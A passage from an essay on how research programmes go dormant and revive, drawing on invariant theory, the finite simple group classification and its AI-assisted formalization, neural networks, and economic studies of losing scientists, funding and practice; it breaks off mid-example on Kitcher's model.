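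Some well-known careers support his argument. Clebsch died at 39. Gordan's most famous student, Emmy Noether, wrote her 1907 dissertation in his style, listing more than 300 invariants and related expressions, and then moved to the more abstract algebra that Hilbert's methods had opened up. In England, Alfred Young did important work on invariants from about 1900, and mathematicians in other fields still use the diagrams he invented for it. But he spent thirty years as a country clergyman, a job that gave him no doctoral students to train.

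A reviewer of *The Death of a Mathematical Theory* complained that it contained no sociology, which Fisher had left for the sequel, and that on many essential points it "betrays a lack of understanding of the subject". Hilbert's theorem still left specialists with work to do. Most of the lists were missing, and Gordan's style of calculation was still the practical way to find them. A school with jobs to offer could have continued this work for a long time. The theorem did give students good reason to stay away, and it may have done its damage through recruitment, since anyone choosing a subject in 1895 could see that Hilbert had settled the most general question and that the exciting methods lay elsewhere. But the theorem alone does not explain why so few people stayed to finish the work, and Fisher's account does.

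Agent foundations lost its main employer because its backers stopped expecting success. Invariant theory declined because it had succeeded, but the effect on the chain of mentors and students was much the same.

David Mumford's *Geometric Invariant Theory* revived invariant theory in 1965, a year before Fisher published his account of the field's death. Mumford, a geometer at Harvard, wanted to construct spaces in which each point stands for one curve, with two curves counting as the same if a change of coordinates turns one into the other. The natural method is to start with a space of equations and merge those that a change of coordinates connects. Invariants are the right functions for describing the merged space because they take the same value on all the equations that merge. But some equations make every basic invariant zero, so the geometer cannot use invariants to tell them apart,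 and the new space behaves badly unless they are removed first. Hilbert had studied these equations in 1893 and found a way to recognise them. Mumford extended the test to a much wider range of problems, and mathematicians now call it the Hilbert–Mumford criterion.

Mumford was therefore able to work from a paper more than seventy years old, without a teacher from Gordan's school. He had learned algebraic geometry, a neighbouring field that had absorbed Hilbert's ideas and kept attracting new researchers. The subject returned as a new programme that used an old theorem. Work on the old programme's task resumed separately once computers could do the calculations, and in 2010 Andries Brouwer and Mihaela Popoviciu published complete lists for two-variable polynomials of degrees nine and ten.

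A theorem about trustworthy successors could be recovered if economists or logicians came to need it, as Mumford recovered a result of Hilbert's. The record of failed repairs is less likely to be recovered, because Hilbert's result was finished, was by a very famous mathematician, and was not hard to find.

### Finite simple groups

Mathematicians nearly lost the ability to reconstruct the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, although the theorem itself would have remained well known.

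A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Any two of these rotations carried out in turn have the same effect as one of the 24, and each rotation has a reverse. A simple group does not break down into smaller groups, and simple groups make up all finite groups roughly as atoms make up molecules. The classification shows that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

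The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up between 10,000 and 15,000 journal pages, in about 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians, nearly all written between 1950 and the early 1980s. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026) describes the work as having little organisation at first. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a strategy in Chicago that divided the problem into cases, and said which were done, which were open and where he expected trouble. Colleagues remember thinking the plan was good but completely unrealistic. By 1976 several of them felt that the proof was nearly finished. The division into cases allowed a young mathematician to work on one case without mastering the others, while Gorenstein kept track of the whole.

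Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, found that the methods spread mainly through teaching and personal contact. Specialists went through the arguments together and used the printed proofs as a kind of shorthand. Their meetings were cheap by the standards of other sciences. The US Air Force's research office paid $133,500, or about $1.3 million in 2025 money, for a year of group theory at Princeton in 1968–69. An important conference in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1976 needed only $8,700. Remmert and Waldecker think that without such events the news would have reached far fewer people and the work would have taken much longer, though they do not claim that the proof would have been impossible.

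In 1981, specialists declared the classification of finite simple groups proved. Students then had less reason to enter the field, and the mathematicians who had built the proof grew old. The danger was that the papers would still be in the libraries, but soon nobody would know which of them belonged to the proof or how they fitted together. Steingart calls this "uninvention", MacKenzie and Spinardi's word for what might happen to nuclear weapons. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, the philosophers Habgood-Coote and Tanswell use the classification to examine how a group can know something in mathematics. If the specialists knew the proof only as a group, that knowledge could disappear even if every paper survived.

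The literature was already misleading about one case in Gorenstein's plan, the "quasithin" groups, for which a certain measure of how the prime 2 interacts with the odd primes is small. Work on this case had produced a manuscript of about 800 pages which, according to Mark Ronan's *The Classification*, never appeared in print. The manuscript was incomplete, and the remaining work turned out to be deep and difficult. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, in two volumes totalling more than 1,200 pages.

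For over twenty years, textbooks could cite the classification of finite simple groups while its proof had a gap, and an outsider would probably have needed a specialist to explain how large the gap was. Michael Aschbacher, who co-wrote the 1,200-page proof that filled it, had been one of the main contributors to the original proof. If the specialists had all retired first, someone working from the journals would have had to discover that a case was missing before they could start proving it. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later repaired another case that the original proof had left out.

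Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon had meanwhile begun a "second-generation" proof, to put the whole argument in one place and one style. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out, and Lyons and Solomon carried on. Their *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups, Number 8* (2018) takes 488 pages to complete a trilogy within the series. Inna Capdeboscq joined them for *Number 9*, and the series was still unfinished in August 2026. Even counting only from the first volume, the rewriting has taken about thirty years, as long as mathematicians took to write most of the original proof.

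Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon also published a 350-page overview of the proof, a quicker way to codify it than rewriting it (Scientific American, 2015). An overview can't replace the proof, but later readers can learn from it which papers to look for and in what order, which is the knowledge Steingart thought was in danger. For a programme about to close, a 350-page overview by people who remember everything would be a much better use of effort than forty years of rewriting.

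### A computer-checked classification

In 2026 AI agents did what Steingart had feared nobody would be able to do, though the first attempt covered only part of the proof. In *FormaTheoria*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a team of agents three books and had them rebuild the proofs of several major theorems in Lean. When the agents met a result they could not yet prove, they looked for its source and worked on that first. This led them to twelve more books and papers, which supplied about two thirds of the pages they consulted. After about seven months they had nearly a million lines of checked code.

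The record of the agents' difficulties is probably the best available measurement of what mathematical texts leave out. The agents met missing hypotheses, an incorrect divisibility condition, and authors who used different definitions of the same object without saying so. They could repair many of these faults from the surrounding text, but a person had to examine the divisibility condition. The amount of unstated context also varied greatly between authors. Eight pages of one book took 4,009 lines of Lean, while eight pages of another took 73,314. Nie and colleagues warn that the agents' own habits and the existing library of proofs also affect these line counts.

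Lean could not check whether the agents had translated a statement faithfully, because a mistranslated statement can still be valid Lean. In a small trial, the agents translated ten statements from the literature, and human judges found six of the translations correct. The number rose to nine when a second agent criticised each draft and returned it for revision, and to ten once the critic had learned from earlier failures. A machine critic can evidently provide much of what a human colleague would.

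On 26 October the company Axiom released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they followed the first-generation proof, and they list 715 papers and books. They did not wait for the second-generation proof.

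The project also revealed that a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem did not work, which the specialists had missed. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, the error was in a proof from 1986, and a finite group served as the counterexample. Lyons and Solomon then helped find another argument, which drew on Solomon's work from 1976.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a large theoretical field can survive in writing. The literature was scattered, inconsistent and in places wrong, yet a company with no history in the subject put it together in under a month. The agents found the error by reading, which is reinvention, but the repair counts as revival because two of the original authors, Lyons and Solomon, helped with it. Nobody knows whether the agents would have found a repair alone a week later or been stuck for a long time.

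Nobody will learn group theory from the formal proof's 43 million lines of code. The proof settles doubts about whether the theorem is true and whether its pieces fit together, but it is much less help to a mathematician who wants to know why the argument takes the form it does, or what to try in a new problem. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that people find AI-generated proofs hard to follow, and propose building a guide to theirs for younger mathematicians. Lyons and Solomon's volumes are still useful for understanding the argument. The classification, unlike the tiling-agents problem, also had an agreed final statement that a team could give its AI agents on the first day.

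### Neural networks

People defending an unfashionable programme most often cite neural networks. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a device that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such devices cannot do.

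The simplest example is a perceptron with two on-off inputs that should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is on. If the weights are u and v and the threshold is t, then t must be at least 0, because the total is 0 when both inputs are off and the answer should be "no". Each input alone should give "yes", so u and v must both be greater than t. Then u + v is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on. A network with an extra layer of units can solve the problem, but in 1969 researchers had no good general way to train one.

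Papert (1988) mocked the popular story that the book *Perceptrons* killed neural network research, much as Hilbert killed invariant theory. He called it a fairy tale in which he had a part. The sociologist Olazaran (1996) argued in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that the book's proofs did not settle the matter by themselves, since researchers at the time read them in different ways. The reading that became official, that neural networks had no future, suited supporters of the rival approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols, who were then establishing their own institutions and funding. When neural networks came back in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history.

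Neural network research stopped in some places and continued in others. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) covers three groups separately. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford turned to adaptive filters, which clean up signals in equipment such as telephone lines, and so kept one of the learning rules in daily use under another name. The group at the Stanford Research Institute moved to symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. A few researchers elsewhere continued, including Stephen Grossberg in Boston, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. By the definition used here, the programme was never quite dormant, although most of the money and students had gone.

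The missing training method was backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Several people discovered it independently. Paul Werbos described its use for neural networks in his 1974 dissertation, to little effect, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986, 17 years after *Perceptrons*. Researchers in the new field kept the old idea of learning by adjusting weights, but they had a method that Rosenblatt had lacked and a larger ambition to explain human thought.

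Neural network research lapsed again from the mid-1990s, when most machine learning researchers preferred methods with better mathematical guarantees. It became hard to publish on neural networks or attract students to them. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) helped sustain the field through this second lull.

Hinton had moved to Canada in 1987, partly, he told CIFAR, because the institute offered him a fellowship that let him do research alongside his teaching in Toronto. In 2004 he, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. CIFAR (2024) says it brought together several disciplines to study how the brain learns to see and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton led the programme for ten years, and Yann LeCun was also an early member. The institute committed about $10 million over ten years.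 According to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, it has renewed the programme four times, most recently in 2025.

CIFAR's million dollars a year, very little for a field that later absorbed trillions, covered only part of the cost. The members already had university posts, and their universities paid for most of their time and housed their students. CIFAR's money paid for regular meetings, some relief from other duties and contact with people who thought the subject was worth a career. MIRI's former researchers would find such a programme useful, but they would also need salaries.

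It is much less clear whether the programme caused the return. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Their network resembled the ones LeCun had used to read handwritten digits around 1990, and they trained it by backpropagation. The big differences were more than a million labelled photographs and two graphics cards made for video games. In a comment on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an online history, a reader argues that hardware was also the obstacle during the first lull, because networks of many parallel units would have needed far more silicon than anyone could afford, while ordinary computers needed very little. Researchers in the 1970s therefore could not have produced the 2012 results, however loyal they were to neural networks.

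Anyone could buy graphics cards, but most of the people who got remarkable results with them had worked on neural networks through the lean years or studied under someone who had. They included Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, which was outside the Canadian programme and won image contests with similar methods in 2011. Training a network involved many small decisions about starting values, step sizes and data preparation, with little theory to guide them. In 1998 practitioners published a book of advice on these decisions, *Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade*, but a newcomer still had to learn which tricks mattered for the problem at hand.

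Cheaper computing and larger datasets probably determined roughly when neural networks could return, and the researchers who had stayed in the field were the ones ready when they did. Without those researchers, others would very likely have rebuilt the methods, since backpropagation had already been discovered several times. The Canadian programme may have brought the return forward by a few years rather than saved the field. Even that could be worth far more than $10 million.

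Researchers rebuilding the field of neural networks would also have had a clear measure of progress in how accurately their networks classified photographs. AI systems that write proofs may one day help revive agent foundations, as graphics cards helped revive neural networks, but agent foundations would have no comparable measure.

### Fields that nobody revived

These histories exist largely because their subjects turned out to matter. Fisher is a partial exception, since he thought he was describing a dead field. Few people spend years interviewing the last members of a speciality that led nowhere, so such histories contain far more revivals than a fair sample would. They also make the stubborn minority look wiser than it was. Hinton was right to persist, but somebody who persisted just as bravely with a bad idea is unlikely to appear in them.

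The waiting times are misleading for the same reason, since they cover only fields that revived. The wait was 72 years for invariant theory, from Hilbert's last major paper on it to Mumford's book, and 17 years for neural networks, from *Perceptrons* to the paper that made backpropagation famous. A field that has been dormant since 1900 has no completed wait to count, and leaving it out makes the typical wait look shorter. Raff's suggestion of treating reproducible papers like patients in a survival study would help here too, because survival analysis can include fields that have not yet revived.

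Some fields deserved to end. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were rings and knots of whirling ether. British physicists and mathematicians worked on the theory for about two decades, and some of their mathematics was excellent. But there is no ether, so more funding and trained successors would only have prolonged the mistake. Peter Guthrie Tait's tables of knots, which he began with Thomson's atoms in mind, became an early part of knot theory, and later mathematicians could use them without learning how to think about ether.

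The same bias affects the price of the Canadian programme. Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* calls it the institute's most notable success, so it was picked from a longer list. CIFAR funds programmes for five years at a time and renews most at least once. One, on gravity and the extreme universe, has continued since 1986. Nobody could have known in 2004 which programme to choose, so a funder who wants another success like neural networks has to budget for a whole portfolio, including programmes that will never produce anything comparable.

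A fairer study would choose its fields without knowing how they turned out. A historian could take the subject headings of a mathematical abstracting journal from 1900, find those under which papers dwindled, and trace each one to the present. In alignment, Arb Research's 2025 list of three inactive agendas could serve the same purpose on a very small scale, if someone checks on those agendas in ten years.

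Even with a fair sample, it is hard to tell from outside whether a programme stopped because its idea was bad or because too few people worked on it. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the first of two parts of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The proof puts the theory on a sound mathematical footing, without approximations, and builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated: "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s."

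If Witten is right, a sound programme went unfinished for about thirty years for lack of nine people. The model could continue it from the written record, but the five physicists who checked that its formal proof addressed the right problem said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page explanation. A funder considering Balaban's approach in 1995 would have seen one man with a long series of very difficult papers and no final theorem, and a hopeless programme could have looked the same.

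## Measured effects of losing researchers, funding and practice

Nobody can test Witten's guess that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. But economists have studied events that took scientists or money away for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, such as a purge, a sudden death or a late grant. They compare the people affected with similar people who were not. Their studies include careers and topics that failed, which histories usually leave out, but all concern disciplines or industries far larger than agent foundations.

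### The dismissals of 1933

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 German universities had dismissed about 15 per cent of their researchers. Mathematics lost 41 of its 224 professors, and those 41 had produced nearly half of the discipline's recent work, weighted by citations. Göttingen dismissed ten of its 17 mathematicians, and in 1934 David Hilbert told the education minister that there was really no mathematics left there. Hamburg and Munich dismissed no mathematicians.

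In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used this unevenness to estimate how much professors matter to their doctoral students. His data cover the 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He asked whether students did worse after 1933 in departments that had lost strong professors, compared with earlier students there and with students in departments that had lost nobody. Most dismissed professors emigrated immediately and could hardly keep supervising from abroad. Their posts often stayed empty for years because the state did not want to pay both a pension and a successor's salary for the same chair.

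Waldinger estimates that if one department's professors were one standard deviation better than another's, its students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertations in a leading journal (24 per cent of all students did) and 10 points more likely to become full professors (19 per cent did). Their work also received 6.3 more lifetime citations, compared with an average of 11.

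These figures don't show what the professors had been passing on. Students may have learned which problems were worth attempting, but they may also have benefited from a famous supervisor's letters of recommendation. Waldinger's measure of quality is also an average across a department. Aachen lost three of its seven mathematicians, and its measured quality went up because those three had been cited less than the others. A student there could still have lost the only professor who understood their speciality.

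Established scientists seem to have coped much better. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) examined physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, and found no sign that losing local colleagues made them less productive, even when the colleagues had been outstanding. An earlier draft (Waldinger, 2008) found the same for colleagues in the same speciality within a department, such as theoretical physics, but it did find an effect among co-authors. A physicist who lost an average co-author became 12.5 per cent less productive, and a chemist 16.5 per cent less, but only if the two had written together in the previous four years. Mathematicians wrote together too rarely for Waldinger to test this. The abstract of the published version mentions only the result for local colleagues, so the co-author estimates deserve less weight.

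This is roughly the pattern to expect if tacit knowledge passes mainly during training, since established scientists already have the skills that students still need to learn. It fits less well with the idea that a group's judgement begins to fade as soon as its members stop sharing an office. However, Waldinger measured publications and citations, which a scientist could keep up for years by working on problems chosen before 1933. The scientists who stayed also belonged to disciplines with hundreds of other members in Germany alone, and they discussed their research by letter. An agent foundations researcher who loses their immediate colleagues may be losing a large part of the field.

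*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing people and losing buildings, using the Nazi dismissals of scientists and the later Allied bombing. It estimates that a department that lost 10 per cent of its staff in the dismissals produced 0.2 standard deviations less research in the short run. A department that lost 10 per cent of its buildings produced 0.05 standard deviations less and eventually recovered. The departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly half a century later. This was partly because good scientists attract others, so departments that lost their best people went on to hire weaker ones.

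A field can keep knowledge that one of its departments loses. Some of what Göttingen lost had only moved: Richard Courant, whom it dismissed, went on to found a mathematics institute in New York. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014) that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in émigré chemists' areas of research, compared with the areas of other German chemists. Most of the increase came from people who were new to those areas. The émigrés brought skills, but they also needed American employers and newcomers to teach. In the terms used here, these areas of chemistry never went dormant, because their mentorship chains continued elsewhere.

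### When a leading scientist dies

A researcher's death removes one person but leaves the institution in place. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. They traced 5,267 of the scientists' co-authors, all medical-school faculty, and compared them with co-authors of similar scientists who had not died.

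After the death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8 per cent, with each paper weighted by how often other scientists cite its journal. The fall was about 5 per cent excluding papers written with the dead scientist. The decline became statistically clear only after three or four years, and the co-authors did not recover. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a scientist's last ideas take time to use up, and that the loss may not be felt until the next grant application.

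On average, the co-authors had not written a paper with the scientist for more than nine years, so the loss of a working collaborator is unlikely to explain their losses. Losing an eminent friend's help with funding also seems an unlikely explanation, because co-authors of scientists with connections to the panels that award federal grants did not suffer more. The largest losses fell on people who worked on closely related topics and on co-authors of the most heavily cited scientists. Working in the same place made little difference, which agrees with Waldinger's finding about local colleagues. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas, though they admit that they could test only some of the ways a powerful friend might help.

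If they are right, this is some of the best evidence that papers do not fully replace their author. Each of these scientists had published about 139 papers, all of which were still available. But a loss of 5 to 8 per cent is modest. These co-authors had finished their training, and many ran their own laboratories with their own grants. The study deliberately excluded students and junior researchers in the dead scientists' laboratories, for whom Waldinger's results suggest the loss would have been larger.

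### How a field can gain

Two of the same economists later asked what happened to the topics the dead scientists had worked on, and got a very different answer. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) takes its title from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths triumph because their opponents eventually die. The article examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, this time including deaths that colleagues could see coming.

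The economists divided the dead scientists' work into 3,076 narrow subfields. For each recent paper from a scientist's laboratory, an algorithm found other papers on the same topic by comparing the words in titles and abstracts and the subject labels assigned by librarians. It found 72 related papers for a 1998 article on how yeast forms spores. Because the method ignored who had worked with or cited whom, it could include papers by people outside the dead scientist's circle. The economists compared these subfields with about 31,000 others whose leading scientists were still alive.

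Former co-authors published 20.7 per cent less in the subfield after the death, but everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Co-authors had written only about 11 of every 100 papers, so their decline removed about two and the others' increase added nearly eight. Overall, the subfield seems to have grown by about 5 per cent, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no growth.

The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be very highly cited. Most of their authors had done little or no work in the subfield before, and they were often experienced researchers from elsewhere. They worked on the subfield's central questions, but used newer ideas from other areas and built little on the dead scientist's work. They rarely overturned what people in the subfield already believed.

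Leading scientists do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Of the 452, only three had recently sat on a federal grant panel and three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own subfield. Most of the growth came after the deaths of the most eminent scientists. It also seems to have been weaker in close-knit subfields, or where the dead scientist's collaborators still held influential positions, though these differences were often too small to be statistically reliable.

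A field can therefore gain when it loses its leaders. However, the entrants did not publish more in total. They wrote fewer papers on what they would otherwise have studied, so society gained only if the new work was more valuable than the work it replaced. The paper draws no policy conclusions, and notes that an influential leader may be useful early in a field's life, when researchers need shared assumptions and methods to build on one another's results.

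Both findings can hold because one is about people and the other about topics. A co-author loses a source of ideas and publishes less. The topic loses some of that co-author's attention, but thousands of other trained biologists can take it up. The result might be good for research on how yeast forms spores, but it did little to preserve the dead laboratory's way of working, which the newcomers mostly ignored.

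The newcomers had advantages that a dormant programme can't offer. American medical schools employ more than 200,000 faculty members, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, kept funding work on these topics. Grants, like papers, fell among former co-authors and rose among everyone else. An outsider who entered the subfield could expect a salary, a laboratory and journals that would consider the work. A programme that loses its funder and teachers as well as its leaders offers none of these, so a similar influx is unlikely. Such a programme is more like a mathematics department after 1933 that had lost its teachers and could not replace them for years, though even those departments continued to employ people.

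The funeral effect also depends on leaders ceasing to discourage others. Soares and Yudkowsky are alive and publicly pessimistic about agent foundations, and outsiders may find contradicting them as uncomfortable as competing with a famous optimist. Some outsiders will contradict them anyway, as the German researchers who wrote about self-modifying software did. Like the newcomers in the life sciences, these researchers applied methods from other fields to a central question.

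Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very small research teams, such as pure mathematics. They add that new researchers may take over more smoothly in fields where people work mostly alone, because no close-knit group blocks them. This could help agent foundations, provided that there are new researchers to take over.

### Interrupted grants

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), by Wei Yang Tham, Joseph Staudt, Elisabeth Ruth Perlman and Stephanie Cheng, examines what happens to everyone on a laboratory's payroll when its funding is interrupted. It concerns the R01, the NIH's standard research grant, which supports a project for several years and can be renewed on application. The NIH sometimes renews a grant late, for example when Congress has not agreed a budget. Tham and colleagues compared people whose laboratories went more than 30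 days without the money with people whose laboratories had their grants renewed on time. They linked university payroll records to tax and census data so they could follow even people who left science.

The damage was concentrated in laboratories that had only one R01. A funding interruption there raised the chance that a staff member would no longer have a job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40 per cent. About half of these additional people appear to have left the country for good, and they became 90 per cent less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20 per cent less than colleagues without an interruption.

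Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were more likely than others to stop being employed in the United States, and pay fell most among trainees and other staff below faculty rank. Universities often keep employing professors between grants, but postdoctoral researchers usually depend on the grant itself, so a short funding gap tends to push out trainees while the professor stays. Under the definition of dormancy used here, the laboratory would look intact because it would still have a full-time researcher and would soon have funding again, even though it had lost the people who were supposed to learn its methods and later teach them.

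The result is more worrying because these projects did eventually get their money. Laboratories that could hope for funding within weeks still lost people, some of them permanently. The comparison is imperfect, because a late renewal may partly reflect reviewers' doubts about a project, and people in weaker laboratories may have had other reasons to leave. Tax records also don't show what a person knew, so someone who had spent five years mastering a difficult technique counts the same as a new arrival.

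In 2025, the NIH began cancelling grants that were already running. Michael Liu and colleagues, in *Characterization of Research Grant Terminations at the National Institutes of Health* (2025), counted 694 cancellations between the end of February and early April, worth about $1.8 billion. The agency later reinstated some of the grants after lawsuits. A cancelled grant probably does more harm than a late one, because junior researchers can't be asked to wait for money that isn't coming. But a count of grants does not show where people went, and the records that Tham and colleagues relied on take years to accumulate. The cancellations also targeted particular subjects, which will make a fair comparison group harder to find but could show what happens when a funder abandons a whole topic rather than a single laboratory.

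Like the single-grant laboratories, MIRI's former theorists depended on one source of money, but they had no university to pay them when it lapsed. The senior theorists lost their salaries too.

### How quickly organisations forget

A third group of studies looks at organisations that kept their buildings and many of their staff but practised less. They come from manufacturing, where a manager can count how many hours it takes to make the same thing again. Workers usually need fewer hours as an organisation gains experience. Economists used to measure experience by adding up everything it had ever produced, which assumes that it never forgets. A depreciation rate drops that assumption. It is the share of accumulated experience that disappears in each period unless new production replaces it:

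experience this month = (1 − depreciation rate) × experience last month + last month's output

Suppose a shipyard has the experience of building 100 ships, and that experience depreciates by 5 per cent a month. If the yard closes, it has 95 ships' worth of experience left after one month, about 90 after two and 54 after a year. If it keeps building five ships a month, it stays at 100, because the new ships replace the experience it loses. If it slows to two or three a month, its experience declines because it loses more than it gains.

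*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, contains the best-known estimate of how quickly production experience is lost. It covers the American shipyards that built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Because the design hardly varied, the researchers could attribute differences in labour per ship to experience. They estimated that yards lost about 25 per cent of their experience a month. Yards that started later were more productive at the outset than the first yards had been, but once in production they gained nothing detectable from what other yards were learning. Their head start resembles the advantage MacKenzie and Spinardi saw in later nuclear programmes.

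A loss of 25 per cent a month is hard to believe, since it would leave a yard with almost none of what it had learned after a year. Peter Thompson returned to the question with better data in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and estimated a loss of roughly 4 to 6 per cent a month. He had shown in an earlier paper that part of the yards' apparent learning came from new equipment, and that quality had fallen as they built faster. The estimates for wartime shipbuilding differ by a factor of about five, even though the products were identical and the records careful, so a rate for anything less well recorded deserves little confidence.

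Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) studied the production of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. The company made 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. When demand fell sharply in the mid-1970s and production slowed, each aircraft began to take more labour than earlier ones had, which suggests that Lockheed was losing experience as well as gaining it. Benkard estimated the loss at about 4 per cent a month, or 39 per cent a year. Layoffs are a likely cause, since they removed some workers and moved others into jobs they did not know. Experience with one version of the aircraft also carried over only partly to the next.

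The three estimates imply very different futures for an organisation that stops work with experience worth 100 units.

| Time since work stopped | 25% a month (Argote and colleagues) | 5% a month (middle of Thompson's range) | 4% a month (Benkard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75 | 95 | 96 |
| 6 months | 18 | 74 | 78 |
| 1 year | 3 | 54 | 61 |
| 2 years | 0.1 | 29 | 38 |

An organisation that loses half of its experience loses less than half of its productivity. In manufacturing, each doubling of experience typically reduces the labour needed by a fifth. At that rate, a shipyard that reopened after a year with 54 of its original 100 units of experience would need about 22 per cent more labour for its first new ship than for the last one it built before closing. With only three units left, it would need about three times as much.

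A constant monthly rate of loss gives implausible results over the periods that matter for a dormant programme. At 4 per cent a month, an organisation would have less than one ten-thousandth of its experience left after twenty years, yet the nuclear weapons complex made Fogbank again after about that long. The estimates come from factories that slowed down or paused briefly, and nobody has observed the same percentage loss continuing for decades. Drawings, tools and general engineering skill presumably limit the total loss, which a constant rate does not take into account.

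These rates are also hard to apply to theory when deciding what to fund. Forgetting shows up in a factory because workers take longer to repeat the same task, but theorists don't prove the same theorem over and over. Skills that theorists use daily, such as noticing when Löb's theorem makes a rule accept everything, may well fade without practice, but we can't calculate how fast without a count of hours per theorem. The manufacturing studies do support a weaker conclusion, that practice has to continue at a reasonable rate. An annual conference might keep a programme nominally active while its members' skills declined, much as Lockheed went on making aircraft while losing the skill to make them cheaply.

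### A few dozen people and no unit of output

Azoulay and colleagues needed data on thousands of co-authors to detect a decline of 5 to 8 per cent. Arb Research found ten pieces of work on agent foundations in the year to November 2025. Chance alone makes a count that small vary by about three from year to year. An 8 per cent decline would be less than one piece of work a year, and it would take more than a century of records both before and after the event to be reasonably sure of it. A fall by half would be visible after two or three years.

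Even a visible fall in output would be hard to explain. Waldinger could compare Göttingen with Hamburg, but there is no second agent foundations programme whose sponsor kept supporting it. The Nazi government chose its victims for reasons unrelated to the promise of their research, and the life scientists' sudden deaths were unrelated to the progress of their subfields. MIRI's leaders, however, acted on doubts about the work, at a time when AI was advancing quickly and drawing young researchers to other subjects. If output fell after 2024, the loss of an employer, the weakness of the ideas and the appeal of working elsewhere could each explain it.

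Choosing what to count would be even harder. Waldinger measured mathematicians by their publications in leading journals, but that would miss the forum posts and recorded conversations where much of the work in agent foundations takes place. In a field of a few dozen people, citations mostly reflect what those people think of one another, and if many outsiders joined, their citations would soon outweigh everyone else's. An algorithm that grouped papers by vocabulary would put any article on self-modifying agents under tiling, whether or not its author knew which repairs had already failed.

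Counts of papers and citations would not capture a judgement like the one Demski and colleagues made about their own theorem. If newcomers published twice as many theorems about trust between agents, but nobody remained who could tell that most of them assumed the problem away, every measure used in these studies would indicate a thriving programme.

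## Models and arguments about what a field forfeits when a minority programme ends

Philosophers of science have studied the value of a small programme by modelling a community that wants only to find the right answer, and asking how many of its researchers should work on the approach that looks best. In these models, some researchers should often work on other approaches, but that result depends on assumptions that agent foundations only partly meets.

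### The value of an extra researcher

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines the chemists of 1787 choosing between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. The evidence slightly favours phlogiston until an experiment shifts it slightly towards Lavoisier. If every chemist follows the evidence, they will all soon switch to the new chemistry. Each has behaved sensibly, but the community has nobody left working on a theory that is almost as well supported.

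Kitcher then considers a simpler case, in which chemists can use either of two methods to find the structure of a molecule. He supposes that a method's chance of success with n people working on it is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance with unlimited staff and k sets how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added. For simplicity, he also assumes that the two methods can't both work, so their chances can be added.

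Suppose there are 20 researchers, k is 0.2 for both methods, and p is 60 per cent for the first and 20 per cent for the second.

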